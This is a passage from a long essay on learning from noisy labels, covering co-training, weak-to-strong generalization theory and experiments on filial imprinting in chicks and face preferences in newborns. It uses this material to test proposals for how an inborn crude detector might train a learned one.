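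So a detector can be useful even if it misses most cats. Suppose it fires on 40% of cats and 10% of other things, and 20% of pictures show cats. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels then fails, because the rule "nothing is a cat" disagrees with only 16% of them while the correct rule disagrees with 20%. Blum and Mitchell fix this by adding noise. If the learner changes a random third of the "not cat" labels to "cat", the labels are wrong for 40% of cats and 40% of other things. The correct rule then disagrees with 40% of the labels, and "nothing is a cat" disagrees with 44%. A search by correlation doesn't need this step, because the formula for corr(*d*, *r*) holds whatever the detector's two error rates are.

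None of this protects a learner from errors that fall unevenly within a class. Angluin and Laird give an example in which every example belongs to the concept, but a tenth are of a rare kind and the rest are of a common kind. The teacher mislabels 60% of the rare kind and 48% of the common kind. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of all the labels, which is still under half. But a rule that leaves out the rare kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner chooses the wrong rule.

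Diochnos shows that a small share of wrong labels can mislead a learner if an adversary chooses which labels to flip. To make the learner wrong on 10% of all examples, the adversary can pick a group that makes up 10% of them and flip slightly more than half of that group's labels, which is just over 5% of all labels. If the flips were random, the same learner could cope with nearly half of all labels being flipped, given enough data. Diochnos proves this for a simple family of rules in which the learner decides separately for each group, but the dogs in case B mislead a learner in much the same way.

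### Adding a second detector

The cat calculation assumed that the detector's mistakes look random to the learner. This is more likely when the learner and the detector use different information. Blum and Mitchell studied examples that come with two views, such as a web page's own words and the words in links that point to it. A crude predictor that uses one view supplies labels for a learner that uses only the other.

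Their main theorem requires the predictor to be "weakly useful", meaning that it fires reasonably often and that its firing makes the target noticeably more likely. If the two views are also independent once the true label is known, and the concept can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples, then this predictor and a supply of unlabelled examples are enough to learn the concept accurately. The cat detector is weakly useful in both cases, since its firing raises the probability of a cat from 20% to 47%. Case B fails the independence condition, because most of the false alarms come from pictures with a dog.

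For the gosling, a detector that responds to movement might train a learner that uses shape and colour. The detector's mistakes would look random to the learner if things that move like a hen, but aren't one, had no typical appearance. This is a strong assumption, since things that move like hens are often other birds. Blum and Mitchell remark that their theorem could count as evidence against exact independence in real data, because such independence would make learning so easy.

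Approximate independence can still be useful. Blum and Mitchell collected 1,051 university web pages and trained classifiers to find course home pages, which made up 22% of them. They started with 12 labelled pages and let two classifiers, one for each view (page text and links), label pages for each other. The combined classifier had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% with only the 12 labelled pages. The text classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.6%. This was a single task with five random splits of the data.

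Combining two crude detectors can also help. Suppose the cat pictures come with sound, and a second detector responds to meowing. It fires on 70% of cats and 20% of everything else, including dogs, and within each kind of thing it fires independently of the first detector. If the learner counts a picture as positive only when both detectors fire, then in case B the positives include 49% of cats, 14% of dogs and fewer than 1% of other things. The positives now correlate more strongly with "cat", the intended target (0.54), than with "cat or dog" (0.45).

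A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first and both must fire to produce a positive label. If either detector could produce a positive label alone, as may be true of the cues for Byrnes's conspecific flag, the wrong target, "cat or dog", would still lead by 0.60 to 0.44. If both had to fire but the second also confused dogs with cats, at the same rates as the first, "cat or dog" would still lead by 0.60 to 0.37.

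### When a weak model trains a strong one

A fixed inborn circuit gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, so its errors depend on the picture's features and aren't random. For this reason, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to applying the older noise theory when one model labels data for another. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns from a less capable one and surpasses it. Interest in the theory grew after experiments in 2023 in which small language models trained larger ones.

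Lang and colleagues explain the improvement through neighbouring examples, such as a film review and a paraphrase of it. Suppose the teacher labels the review wrongly but most of its paraphrases correctly. A learner that gives similar inputs the same answer can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so it does better to ignore the mistake. In the simplest version of their result, for a learner that always treats neighbours alike, the true error within a class is at most

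disagreement with the teacher + α · (1 − 3*c*/2),

where α is the teacher's error rate in that class and must be below one half. The number *c* measures how well correctly labelled examples connect to wrongly labelled ones. It is about 1 if any sizeable share of the correct examples has neighbours among at least the same share of the wrong ones. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time and the learner disagrees with it 20% of the time, the learner's true error is at most 10% when *c* is 1. When *c* is 0.5 the limit is 25%, which promises no improvement.

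In case B, a mislabelled dog has other dogs as its neighbours, and the detector mislabels 70% of those too. A learner that treats neighbours alike then spreads the mistake to the remaining 30%. The theorem allows finer groups than "cat" and "not cat", but if dogs form their own group, the detector's error rate on that group is above one half and the guarantee no longer holds.

Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews, using a teacher that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. The learner was a simple classifier that used the internal representations of a pretrained language model. For negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the learner only 4%. For positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the learner 35%. The estimated value of *c* was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for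 positive ones, so the learner improved on the teacher where the theory predicted it would.

They also point out that a learner given only word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and copy the teacher exactly. A learned detector could likewise copy the crude detector if its inputs included the cues the crude detector uses. Byrnes's sketch reduces this risk by taking inputs mainly from late stages of vision, although a simple blob or movement signal might still be present there.

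Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach the related conclusion that a learner that fits a weighted sum of fixed representations copies only those of the teacher's errors that its own main representations can express. In their toy example, the correct answer *y* and an unrelated disturbance *z* both have variance 1. The teacher can't separate the two, and its best possible prediction is 0.6*y* + 0.49*z*, which has a mean squared error of 0.4. The student represents *y* cleanly and doesn't represent *z*, so it can learn only the first part of the teacher's answer. It predicts 0.6*y*, which has an error of 0.16. The remaining error is one of scale, as it was for the cat learner, because 0.6*y* still puts every example in the right order.

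If the student could also represent *z*, it would copy the disturbance and do no better than the teacher. A richer world model can therefore be a disadvantage. A learner that could represent cats, but neither dogs nor anything that went with being a dog, would treat the false alarms in case B as random noise. Xue and colleagues turned their theory into a measure of how much two models' representations overlap. In tests with 150 small models and 52 language models, the measure predicted fairly well which weak teachers would produce good students, without using any correct labels.

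For learners that make the best squared-error fit with fixed features, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the general point in one equation:

student's error = the part of the truth it cannot represent + the part of the teacher's error it can represent.

The cat example fits this equation. The detector's mean squared error is 0.22 in both cases. A learner with separate representations for cats, dogs and other things can represent the truth perfectly, so the first term is zero. It learns the detector's average firing rate for each kind, which gives an error of 0.05 in case A and about 0.12 in case B. Both errors are lower than the detector's, but in case B the learner outputs 0.7 for both cats and dogs.

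Li and Cai also show that a learner can't always work out from unlabelled experience which of several teachers to trust. They construct two worlds in which a learner would observe the same things, but the best weights for its two teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. With a few correct labels, the learner could work out which weights to use. A newborn with two conflicting crude detectors has no such labels, so the balance between them would have to be inborn. Natural selection could set it over generations, because animals that trusted the wrong detector would leave fewer offspring.

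Other theoretical papers bear on how crude the detector can be and when training should stop. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) analyse a simplified model in which a student trained on labels barely better than guesses either learns the task well or ends up guessing too, depending on the conditions. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) find that when data are plentiful, a small neural network corrects its teacher's errors early in training but can get worse again if training continues. By analogy, a short sensitive period might end training before a learned detector copies the crude detector's quirks, but this is only a suggestion because their network and data are so unlike a bird's brain.

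*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a problem closer to case B, in which misleading features are correlated with the right answer in the training data. The student picks up less of the teacher's reliance on those features if the two models represent them differently. This again favours a learned detector whose inputs differ from the crude detector's.

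All these theories assume, as Cannell's and Byrnes's proposals do, that the student already has useful representations. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by proving that weak labels can elicit a feature the strong model had already learned while leaving its other features intact.

### Cannell's remedy

Cannell would supplement the crude labels with "strong priors", meaning expectations drawn from the cortex's model of what the world normally looks like. The learned detector should respond to a picture only if the crude detector would probably call it a cat and it also resembles the pictures the brain met during the sensitive period. Roughly,

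response = P(fires | picture) × typicality,

where typicality is high for pictures like those in early experience and low for anything strange. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the general idea some support. They prove, for a simple linear model, that a student can beat its teacher if its built-in preferences among solutions suit the target better. But a preference for the familiar suits the target only if the wrong targets are unfamiliar.

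Cannell had in mind a situation with no dogs during the sensitive period. "Cat" and "cat or dog" then match the detector equally well, so the labels can't distinguish them. A dog or stuffed toy that appears later might fool the crude detector, but the learned one can reject it because it looks unlike anything in its training. This remedy doesn't help in case B, because dogs are as common as cats in the training pictures and just as typical.

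Read more generously, Cannell's idea is that the brain sorts pictures into natural groups and accepts or rejects each group as a whole. Lang and colleagues' argument about neighbours is similar. Suppose the detector fires on 45% of dogs, with the total number of false alarms unchanged. A search by correlation would wrongly choose "cat or dog" over "cat", because "cat or dog" correlates better with the detector once it fires on more than 39% of dogs. A majority vote within each group would correctly exclude the dogs, though it would include them if the detector fired on 70% of them.

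If the standard of typicality stays fixed after the sensitive period, the learned detector will reject genuine cases that look new, such as an unfamiliar breed of cat. If the standard changes as the world model learns, dogs will become typical once the animal has seen enough of them, and the standard will no longer protect against them. A hatchling has also seen too little to judge what is typical.

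Cannell adds that evolution could adjust the crude detector to suit this kind of learning. The calculations suggest that the adjustment would mainly have to make the detector accurate about siblings, other adult birds and whatever else a hatchling is likely to meet, because errors matter in proportion to how often they occur during the sensitive period. A gosling's detector can respond to boots without harm if there are no boots near the nest. On this account, a detector that works well in the wild could fail badly when an experimenter chooses what the bird sees first.

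## Imprinting experiments with chicks and ducklings

Douglas Spalding described imprinting in 1873, but Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) reports that geese from Lorenz's incubator became attached to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching, which was sometimes Lorenz's boots. Lorenz believed that the attachment was irreversible.

Most later experiments have used domestic chicks, which can walk soon after hatching and can hatch in the dark, so an experimenter controls everything they see. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes the usual procedure. A chick about a day old spends up to an hour or so in a running wheel, facing a rotating red box that is lit from inside. Later it can run towards either the red box or an unfamiliar blue cylinder. Its preference score is the percentage of its running that goes towards the red box,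 so 50 means no preference and 100 means it ran only towards the box. Fifteen minutes of exposure can produce a preference that lasts at least two days.

### Preferences in chicks that have seen nothing

Byrnes's gosling sketch needs an inborn detector that works before the bird has learned anything about its mother. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) tested 765 chicks for such a detector. The chicks had hatched in total darkness. Two hours after hatching, each chick spent half an hour on a slow treadmill, still in the dark, because earlier work had shown that inborn preferences need some physical activity to develop. It then spent six minutes in a runway with a screen at each end, each showing 13 moving points of light. In one animation, the points followed the joints of a walking hen.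 In another, they kept the shape of a hen but rotated as a rigid object, and in a third they moved at random.

The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the rigid or random points (95 chicks in each comparison). But they showed no preference between the walking hen and a scrambled hen, in which every point moved as before but from a shifted position, so the figure no longer looked like a hen. They also showed no preference between a walking hen and a walking cat. They seem to be attracted to the way vertebrates move in general, with some points staying a fixed distance apart, as on a single limb, while their distance from the rest of the body changes.

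Half an hour of walking in the dark can't have taught the chicks what a walking hen looks like, so the preference is probably inborn. However, *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* (Matsushima, Izumi and Vallortigara, 2024) describes the effect in completely inexperienced chicks as relatively small.

Chicks are also predisposed to prefer things that look like a hen. Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn studied this preference in the 1980s with a stuffed junglefowl, which resembles the presumed wild ancestor of the chicken. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019), experimenters took the stuffed bird apart and showed chicks the pieces in various arrangements. The head and neck mattered most, and later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and beak. This detector is crude too, because chicks will approach a stuffed duck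 or even a stuffed polecat, a predator.

A chick that sits quietly in a dark incubator doesn't show the preference for the hen. Handling the chick or putting it in a running wheel about 10 to 40 hours after hatching is enough to bring the preference out, even if the chick has never seen a hen. McCabe suggests that the trigger is mild stress, such as a chick would feel if it lost its family. Approaching the nearest animal would then usually be a good idea, because chickens live in groups and most animals nearby would be other chickens.

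Other cues are even simpler. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks approach things that are red or large. Responses to some cues depend on sex. In Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, inexperienced female chicks preferred two point-light hens facing each other to two standing back to back, while males had no preference. Some plausible cues don't attract chicks. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* reports that males had no preference between an object that always kept the same end forward and one that didn't, and that females preferred the one that didn't, although the researchers had expected the opposite preference.

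A detector that can't tell a hen from a cat may still do little harm in nature because, as Vallortigara and colleagues point out, the first animal a chick meets is much more likely to be its mother than a cat.

### Searching for the detector in the brain

*Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from single neurons in week-old chicks that had never seen a face. The experimenter wore a black mask, and the cages had no reflective surfaces. The chicks watched a screen showing a head outline with dark spots inside. Of 540 neurons in a higher processing area of the forebrain, 43 (8%) responded differently to spots arranged as two eyes above a beak than to each of six alternatives, such as the same three spots upside down or the eyes alone. Most of these neurons fired more for the face, and their response weakened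 if the eyes were off-centre.

When the researchers shuffled the records of which picture the chick had seen on each trial, the same analysis still picked out about 20 neurons by chance, so up to half of the 43 could be false positives. The excess over chance is still statistically clear. Another 39 neurons preferred the beak alone. So there is good evidence that some neurons respond selectively to faces without experience of faces, but the chicks had a week of other visual experience, and the recordings don't show whether these neurons cause a chick to approach anything.

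The neurons' location in the forebrain also conflicts with Byrnes's proposal that the crude detector is in the optic tectum. However, the tectum supplies much of the visual input to this part of the forebrain, and *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) points out that the neurons' activity distinguishes faces very soon after the picture appears. An earlier stage may therefore detect the faces. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011) offers indirect support for a route through the tectum, since no forebrain lesion tested by then had removed the predisposition.

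Other evidence doesn't favour the tectum. One study measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. According to McCabe, it found no significant difference in the tectum between chicks that preferred an intact stuffed fowl to a scrambled one and chicks with the opposite preference. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2019) found that the sight of a stuffed hen activates part of the amygdala in inexperienced chicks, though the amygdala could be reacting to a signal from the tectum. Kobylkov and Vallortigara consider the amygdala a promising place to look for the detector, but say its location is still unknown. If the crude detector is in the amygdala, Cannell was right to ask why the amygdala couldn't hold both it and the learned one.

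### A region for the learned preference

Researchers know much more about where the learning happens. In the 1970s, Horn, Patrick Bateson and their colleagues found that chemical activity in one part of the chick's forebrain rose in proportion to how much the chick had learned about an object. This region is now called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM (IMHV in older papers). If experimenters remove it on both sides before training, the chick doesn't imprint. McCabe reports that the experimenters noticed no other effects on behaviour.

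In 1984, Horn and McCabe compared the results of several such experiments. Removing the IMM eliminated the learned preference in chicks trained on a coloured box or cylinder, but only reduced it in chicks trained on a stuffed fowl. The obvious explanation is that the chicks trained on the fowl had both a learned preference for it, which depended on the IMM, and an inborn one, which did not. A drug called DSP4, which depletes the chemical messenger noradrenaline, also affects the two differently. At a dose that impairs imprinting, it only delays the inborn predisposition.

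This is what one would expect if the crude detector and the learned detector are separate circuits, as they are in Byrnes's sketch, but it doesn't show that the crude detector trains the learned one. To show that, experimenters would need to remove the crude detector and find that learning suffers, and these experiments removed only the learned detector.

The IMM behaves like a learned detector in several ways. After chicks are trained for 100 minutes on the red box or the blue cylinder, more places in their IMM respond to the training object than in untrained chicks, but the number that respond to the other object is no higher. The learning can also be far more precise than the predisposition. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed junglefowl, chicks could tell it from another with similar plumage, but chicks whose IMM had been removed beforehand could not. So a chick with a detector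 that doesn't distinguish hens from polecats can learn to recognise a particular hen. But only one bird was present during training, so the chick didn't have to work out which of the detector's firings were mistakes.

Chicks without an IMM can still learn to tell two visual stimuli apart in other tasks. This counts against the simplest version of shard theory, in which ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to explain the attachment. If it were, a chick that can learn which of two pictures brings a reward should also be able to learn to approach its mother. The attachment could still come from reinforcement learning that depends specifically on the IMM.

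In another experiment that McCabe describes, researchers created a preference without showing the chicks anything. They stimulated the IMM electrically for five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts per second. The chicks then sat on a small trolley between two flashing lights and moved towards the one that flashed at the rate they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain instead had no such effect. No flashing light had triggered a crude detector during the stimulation, so the right activity in the IMM seems to be enough for learning. But the electrodes might also have activated fibres that normally deliver a teaching signal, so the experiment doesn't rule out the need for one.

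The learned preference doesn't stay in the IMM either. If experimenters remove the right side of the IMM soon after training, the preference still depends on the left side a day later. But if they remove the left side first and wait about a day before removing the right, the chick keeps its preference with no IMM. By then another region, whose location is unknown, can support the memory. Byrnes's learned detector has a single fixed output route, whereas in a chick, either the memory outside the IMM has its own route to the circuits for approach and reward, or the two memories share a route further along.

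Ducklings have surprisingly abstract representations soon after hatching, which bears on the objection that a day-old gosling or chick has had little time to build a world model. In a 2016 study by Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik, ducklings spent about half an hour watching a moving pair of objects that had either the same shape or different shapes. Given a choice between two new pairs, they preferred the one with the relation they had seen before. The same happened with colours. The ducklings may have learned to represent sameness in their first hours or been born able to do so, but either way the representation was available in time for imprinting.

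### When training stops

The sensitive period in chicks is longer than the three hours given in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* (2023) puts it at roughly the first to the third day, and its length depends on chemistry and experience as well as age.

Yamaguchi and colleagues discovered much of the chemistry in 2012. T₃, the active form of thyroid hormone, peaks in a chick's brain around hatching. When the chick sees an object it can imprint on, blood vessels in its brain make more of an enzyme that converts the inactive hormone into T₃, and the level rises again. A drug that blocks the enzyme impairs imprinting. Chicks four to six days old can't normally imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* (2022) reports that they can about 30 minutes after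 an injection of T₃. T₃ can't extend the imprinting period beyond about ten days after hatching. In terms of the training rule, T₃ seems to control the learning rate.

Imprinting can also end the period by itself. A chick attached to one object approaches it and avoids others, so it spends little time near anything new. McCabe warns that this avoidance doesn't prove the chick has lost the ability to learn. In one experiment, chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball switched their preference to a ball of the other colour after spending a long time with it.

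The switch may not last. When other researchers repeated the experiment and then isolated the chicks for three days, the first preference returned. Bolhuis and Bateson showed in 1990 that this happened whichever of two objects the chicks had seen first, so it wasn't because one object was more attractive to begin with. Even so, chicks that have imprinted twice can imprint on a third object.

Lorenz was therefore wrong about chicks, at least in the laboratory, and Byrnes's permanent stop is wrong for them too. Cannell cited the supposed failure of misimprinted birds to recover as evidence that the learned circuit takes over completely, and that evidence is now weaker. Byrnes could easily replace the permanent stop with a learning rate that falls but can rise again. His model would need another change to explain why the first preference returns, because the weights in the pseudocode change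 only during training, so three days of isolation couldn't reverse a preference. Perhaps the second memory fades faster than the first, or the brain stores the two separately.

The preference also depends on when the chick rests after training. In one experiment that McCabe reviews, some chicks could rest undisturbed in the dark between 5 and 11 hours after training began. Others spent those hours in a wheel that turned for a minute at a random time in every half hour, and rested afterwards. The next day, the chicks that had rested first had a mean preference score of 84.8. The others averaged 56.2, which was not significantly different from no preference. The number of neurons in the IMM that responded to the training object had roughly doubled in the first group and had fallen back in the second. So the chick's learned detector keeps changing after the object disappears, unlike the one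 in the pseudocode.

### What chicks will work to see

A chick might follow a hen by reflex, so a better test of whether it finds a sight rewarding is whether it will perform an arbitrary action to see it. Jackson and Bateson tried this in 1974, in an experiment that McCabe describes. They exposed chicks to either a red or a yellow stimulus and then let them press a pedal to see one colour or the other. After an hour of exposure, the chicks chose to see the familiar colour. Some had trained on red and others on yellow, so their choice depended on what they had learned and not on an inborn liking for one colour.

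But after only 15 minutes of exposure, the chicks worked to see the other colour, and after 30 minutes they still tended to, though less strongly. This doesn't fit a reward that simply grows as the learned detector gets better at recognising the object. Bateson suggests that a liking for the familiar and a liking for slight novelty both develop during exposure, and that the liking for novelty is stronger for a while. A chick that has just learned to recognise its mother from one side would then be keen to see her from another.

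This could help the chick form a single representation of her. Chicks that saw two views of a model hen alternate quickly took longer to learn to tell the views apart than chicks that saw them alternate more slowly, as if they treated the two views as one thing. In a similar experiment with artificial objects, this grouping depended on the memory outside the IMM. For Byrnes, the simplest way to account for the novelty result is to include curiosity among the other drives in the reward function. The learned detector's contribution could then grow steadily while curiosity temporarily outweighed it.

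The pedal experiment shows that learned familiarity affects reward, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with shard theory over whether the attraction would outlast the inborn signal that built it. Miura and Matsushima (2016) tested this over a short period in *Biological motion facilitates filial imprinting*. They trained some chicks on a walking hen made of red or yellow points, then offered them a choice between a plain red screen and a plain yellow one. Even without the hen's movement, the chicks preferred the colour they had trained on, both then and the next day. Over longer periods, the evidence points the other way. Matsushima and colleagues say that preferences for artificial objects are short-lived and gradually give way to a preference for more natural ones, such as a stuffed hen.

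That change could mean that the old attraction is fading, as shard theory predicts. It could also mean that the attraction to the hen is growing while the old one stays the same, because a choice between two objects measures only the difference in attraction. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by letting chicks press a pedal for the old object each day with no hen present.

### Label, attention or competition

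A chick's inborn preferences could label what it sees as mother-like, as Byrnes proposes, or they could only direct its attention while its brain learns about whatever is in view. They might instead have no effect on learning, and only compete with the learned preference when the chick decides where to go.

There is little doubt that the crude detector and the learned circuit compete. Chicks that imprinted on something artificial still shift gradually towards a stuffed hen, so the predisposition can work against what they have learned. At least for chicks, this answers the question about showing a goose to a gosling that has imprinted on a boot. The crude detector still influences behaviour, and the learned circuit doesn't completely take over. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues, 2021) reports that chicks prefer a familiar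 object more strongly if it is one they spontaneously approach. Competition would explain this, but so would labelling or attention, since either would make the chick learn more.

Most researchers in the field think the predispositions also direct attention. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024) describes them as a guide to the features social partners are likely to have, and McCabe takes a similar view. In this two-process theory, one system brings the chick to the right kind of object and another learns what the object looks like.

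Chicks imprint on things that barely trigger the known predispositions, which is a good reason to prefer the attention account to the labelling account. Miura and Matsushima trained chicks on five displays, including a rotating toy made of LEGO blocks and a motionless screen filled with colour. The plain screen attracted as many approaches as the toy and produced as strong a colour preference. It had no face and did not move, so neither the face detector nor the motion detector should have labelled it as a mother.

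Labelling could still explain the result with the screen if the crude detector also responds to size and colour, since the screen was large and some chicks saw it in red. But if the detector treats almost anything conspicuous as mother-like, its label indicates only that something conspicuous is in view. A system that learned about whatever caught the chick's eye would behave in the same way.

When the display consists only of small points, the kind of movement does matter. Chicks in the same study learned the colour of a walking hen better than that of motionless points. In a second experiment, with ten chicks in each group, chicks learned about as well from a scrambled chick as from a walking one, but much less from a chick-shaped set of points that slid along rigidly. Vallortigara and colleagues had also found that inexperienced chicks approach a scrambled hen as readily as an intact one,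 and a rigid hen less readily. Chicks therefore learn from the same displays that the motion detector responds to, including the scrambled ones it responds to by mistake.

The detector could produce this match through attention, since chicks ran towards the walking and scrambled figures more often. But within most groups, the chicks that approached most often did not learn the most, and among chicks trained on the walking hen, those that approached more often learned slightly less. If being drawn to the screen were all that mattered, they should have learned more, although a chick can also look at a screen without running towards it.

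Miura, Nishi and Matsushima (2020), in *Combined predisposed preferences for colour and biological motion*, tried to separate learning from attention by showing each of 171 chicks, in groups of about ten, two animations at once. The chicks came to prefer red when a red figure walked while a yellow one slid along rigidly, but they didn't come to prefer yellow when the motions were swapped. An inborn bias towards red seems to have prevented this. Training with the yellow walker did make chicks prefer yellow if they had first watched an artificial object moving rigidly, which strengthens the preference for biological motion.

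This is the best evidence for labelling, because strengthening the crude detector changed what chicks learned from the same display. The researchers argue that showing both figures together made the chicks attend to them equally, but a chick could still have looked at one for longer. Recording where each chick looked would help, because attention would be a poor explanation if chicks learned the walker's colour even after looking at both figures for the same time.

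An innate detector can't supply labels for learning that happens before it works, and imprinting may begin that early. Watching a rigid toy brings out a chick's preference for biological motion, so the chick can start to imprint on the toy before that preference is fully active. The preference for a hen's appearance may also develop after a chick has begun to imprint on something else.

Matsushima and colleagues use this order to explain how a chick becomes attached to its mother. In their account, the chick can first attach to almost anything that moves. This attachment raises the level of thyroid hormone, which keeps the sensitive period open and brings out the preference for biological motion. The chick is then drawn to living animals while it can still learn, and forms a second, more lasting attachment to its mother. In this account, the crude detector matters mainly for the second attachment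 and does not need to supply a label.

Two experiments support the link with the thyroid hormone T₃. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, trained chicks on a rotating red toy. In day-old chicks, a drug that blocks T₃ production lowered both their preference for the toy and their preference for biological motion. In four-day-old chicks, T₃ clearly increased imprinting, but its effect on the motion preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study's final analysis included only 42 chicks. Some chicks imprinted strongly but showed little preference for biological motion, so a chick evidently doesn't need that preference to learn.

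In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T₃*, Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) tested 190 chicks with two red discs. One moved at a constant speed and the other sped up and slowed down, as a living thing might. Day-old chicks preferred the disc that changed speed, but three-day-old chicks did not. Blocking T₃ removed the preference on the first day, and injecting T₃ restored it on the third day, but only in females. Three-day-old females injected without the hormone preferred the constant-speed disc, perhaps because the needle had frightened them, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Lorenzi and colleagues argue that learning and the early preferences depend on the same hormone because reopening learning would be of little use without also restoring the preferences that guide it. This idea is attractive, but it would apply equally if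 those preferences only directed attention rather than carrying reward.

Activity in the IMM is a more direct clue, and it doesn't favour a simple teaching signal. In the study that found no difference in the tectum, chicks that didn't prefer the intact fowl had more Fos in the IMM than chicks that did. If the crude detector trained the IMM by exciting it, the opposite result would be more likely. However, the IMM neurons that produce Fos during imprinting appear to be mostly inhibitory, so more Fos there needn't mean more activity overall.

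On present evidence, attention and the control of timing explain most of what chicks do, and only the experiment with two simultaneous animations gives labelling much independent support. A stronger test would be to silence the crude detector while a chick watches a hen at such close range that it can hardly look at anything else. The chick should still imprint on her if the detector only directs attention, but should learn little or nothing if the detector supplies the label. Experimenters would first have to find the detector, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara say it is still unclear whether even the face-selective neurons they have recorded play any role in later learning.

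## Face detection in newborns, monkeys and the brainstem

Mark Johnson, who had studied the chick's inborn preference for a hen's head and neck, later looked for something similar in human babies. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) argue that babies are born with some information about the structure of a face, which they call CONSPEC. It makes newborns look towards face-like patterns. A separate system, CONLERN, learns what other people look like, but it doesn't affect where a baby looks until about two months of age.

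This resembles Byrnes's pair of crude and learned detectors, but CONSPEC trains CONLERN by changing what the baby looks at, not by supplying a label. Suppose a face is one of four things in view. A baby with no preference would look at it a quarter of the time, and a baby with CONSPEC might look at it half the time. CONLERN would then have twice as much visual input from faces and could learn from it the way the cortex learns about anything else. But it would get no signal that faces matter more than other objects, and the theory doesn't connect its output to reward.

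### What newborns follow

In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues slowly moved head-shaped boards past babies who were about nine minutes old on average. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawn face than to follow scrambled features or a blank board. Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1991 with babies in their first hour and got the same basic result. They also found that the preference declined during the second month, roughly when CONLERN should start to take over.

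An hour leaves little time to learn about faces, and *Face processing in animal models* (2024) cites evidence that the preference might already exist in the last three months of pregnancy. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* used the same pictures to compare human newborns with newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. Both species preferred a face to visual noise that matched it in some basic properties.

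Visual noise is an easy comparison, though, and many researchers doubt that newborns look for faces as such. Newborns prefer patterns with more dots at the top than at the bottom, whether or not the pattern looks like a face. Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade suggest in *Cortex Is Cortex* that early face looking may partly reflect this "top-heavy" bias. The bias could have evolved in many species because events above the horizon are often important for survival. Newborns also prefer dark eyes on a light background, which might suggest an eye detector, but critics attribute this preference to simple contrast.

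*The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months, babies still prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns. Morton and Johnson would expect this shift from a crude bias to a more accurate one, and so would Byrnes.

For Byrnes's proposal, it doesn't matter much whether the inborn bias is for faces or for top-heavy patterns, because most top-heavy patterns that come close to a newborn are probably faces. Livingstone and her co-authors support Johnson's idea that a system below the cortex starts babies looking at faces, though they reject an inborn face template.

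*Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) explains why masks may not be a good way to separate the two accounts. A masked face still has dark eyes near the top, so both accounts can predict that newborns will look at it. The top-heavy account predicts otherwise only if the baby mistakes the top edge of the mask for the bottom of the face. A baby who saw only masked faces for two months might still have trouble later, because CONLERN would have learned from incomplete examples.

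*Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes a study of newborns with a family history of autism, who preferred upside-down faces and non-biological motion. These preferences distinguished them fairly well from other newborns (0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If the inborn bias trains later face perception, babies who lack it should learn about faces more slowly or differently. But a family history isn't a diagnosis, and genes that affect the bias could also affect later learning directly.

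### The newborn cortex

In the original theory, CONSPEC works below the cortex, and the cortex takes over later. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to record brain activity in babies one to four days old as the babies watched patterns fade in and out 0.8 times a second. Brain activity followed that rhythm more strongly for an upright face-like pattern than for the same pattern upside down. The estimated sources of this response were in parts of the cortex that overlap with the adult face network, and the researchers concluded that a cortical route for faces already works at birth.

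If they are right, the cortex may have its own inborn bias towards faces, which would cast doubt on the clean division between an inborn detector below the cortex and a learner inside it. But the babies had at least a day to see faces before the test. A deeper structure may also have detected the upright pattern and directed more of their attention to it, which would strengthen the response in the cortex. Scalp EEG mostly picks up activity near the surface of the brain, so it isn't suited to finding a detector in the brainstem.

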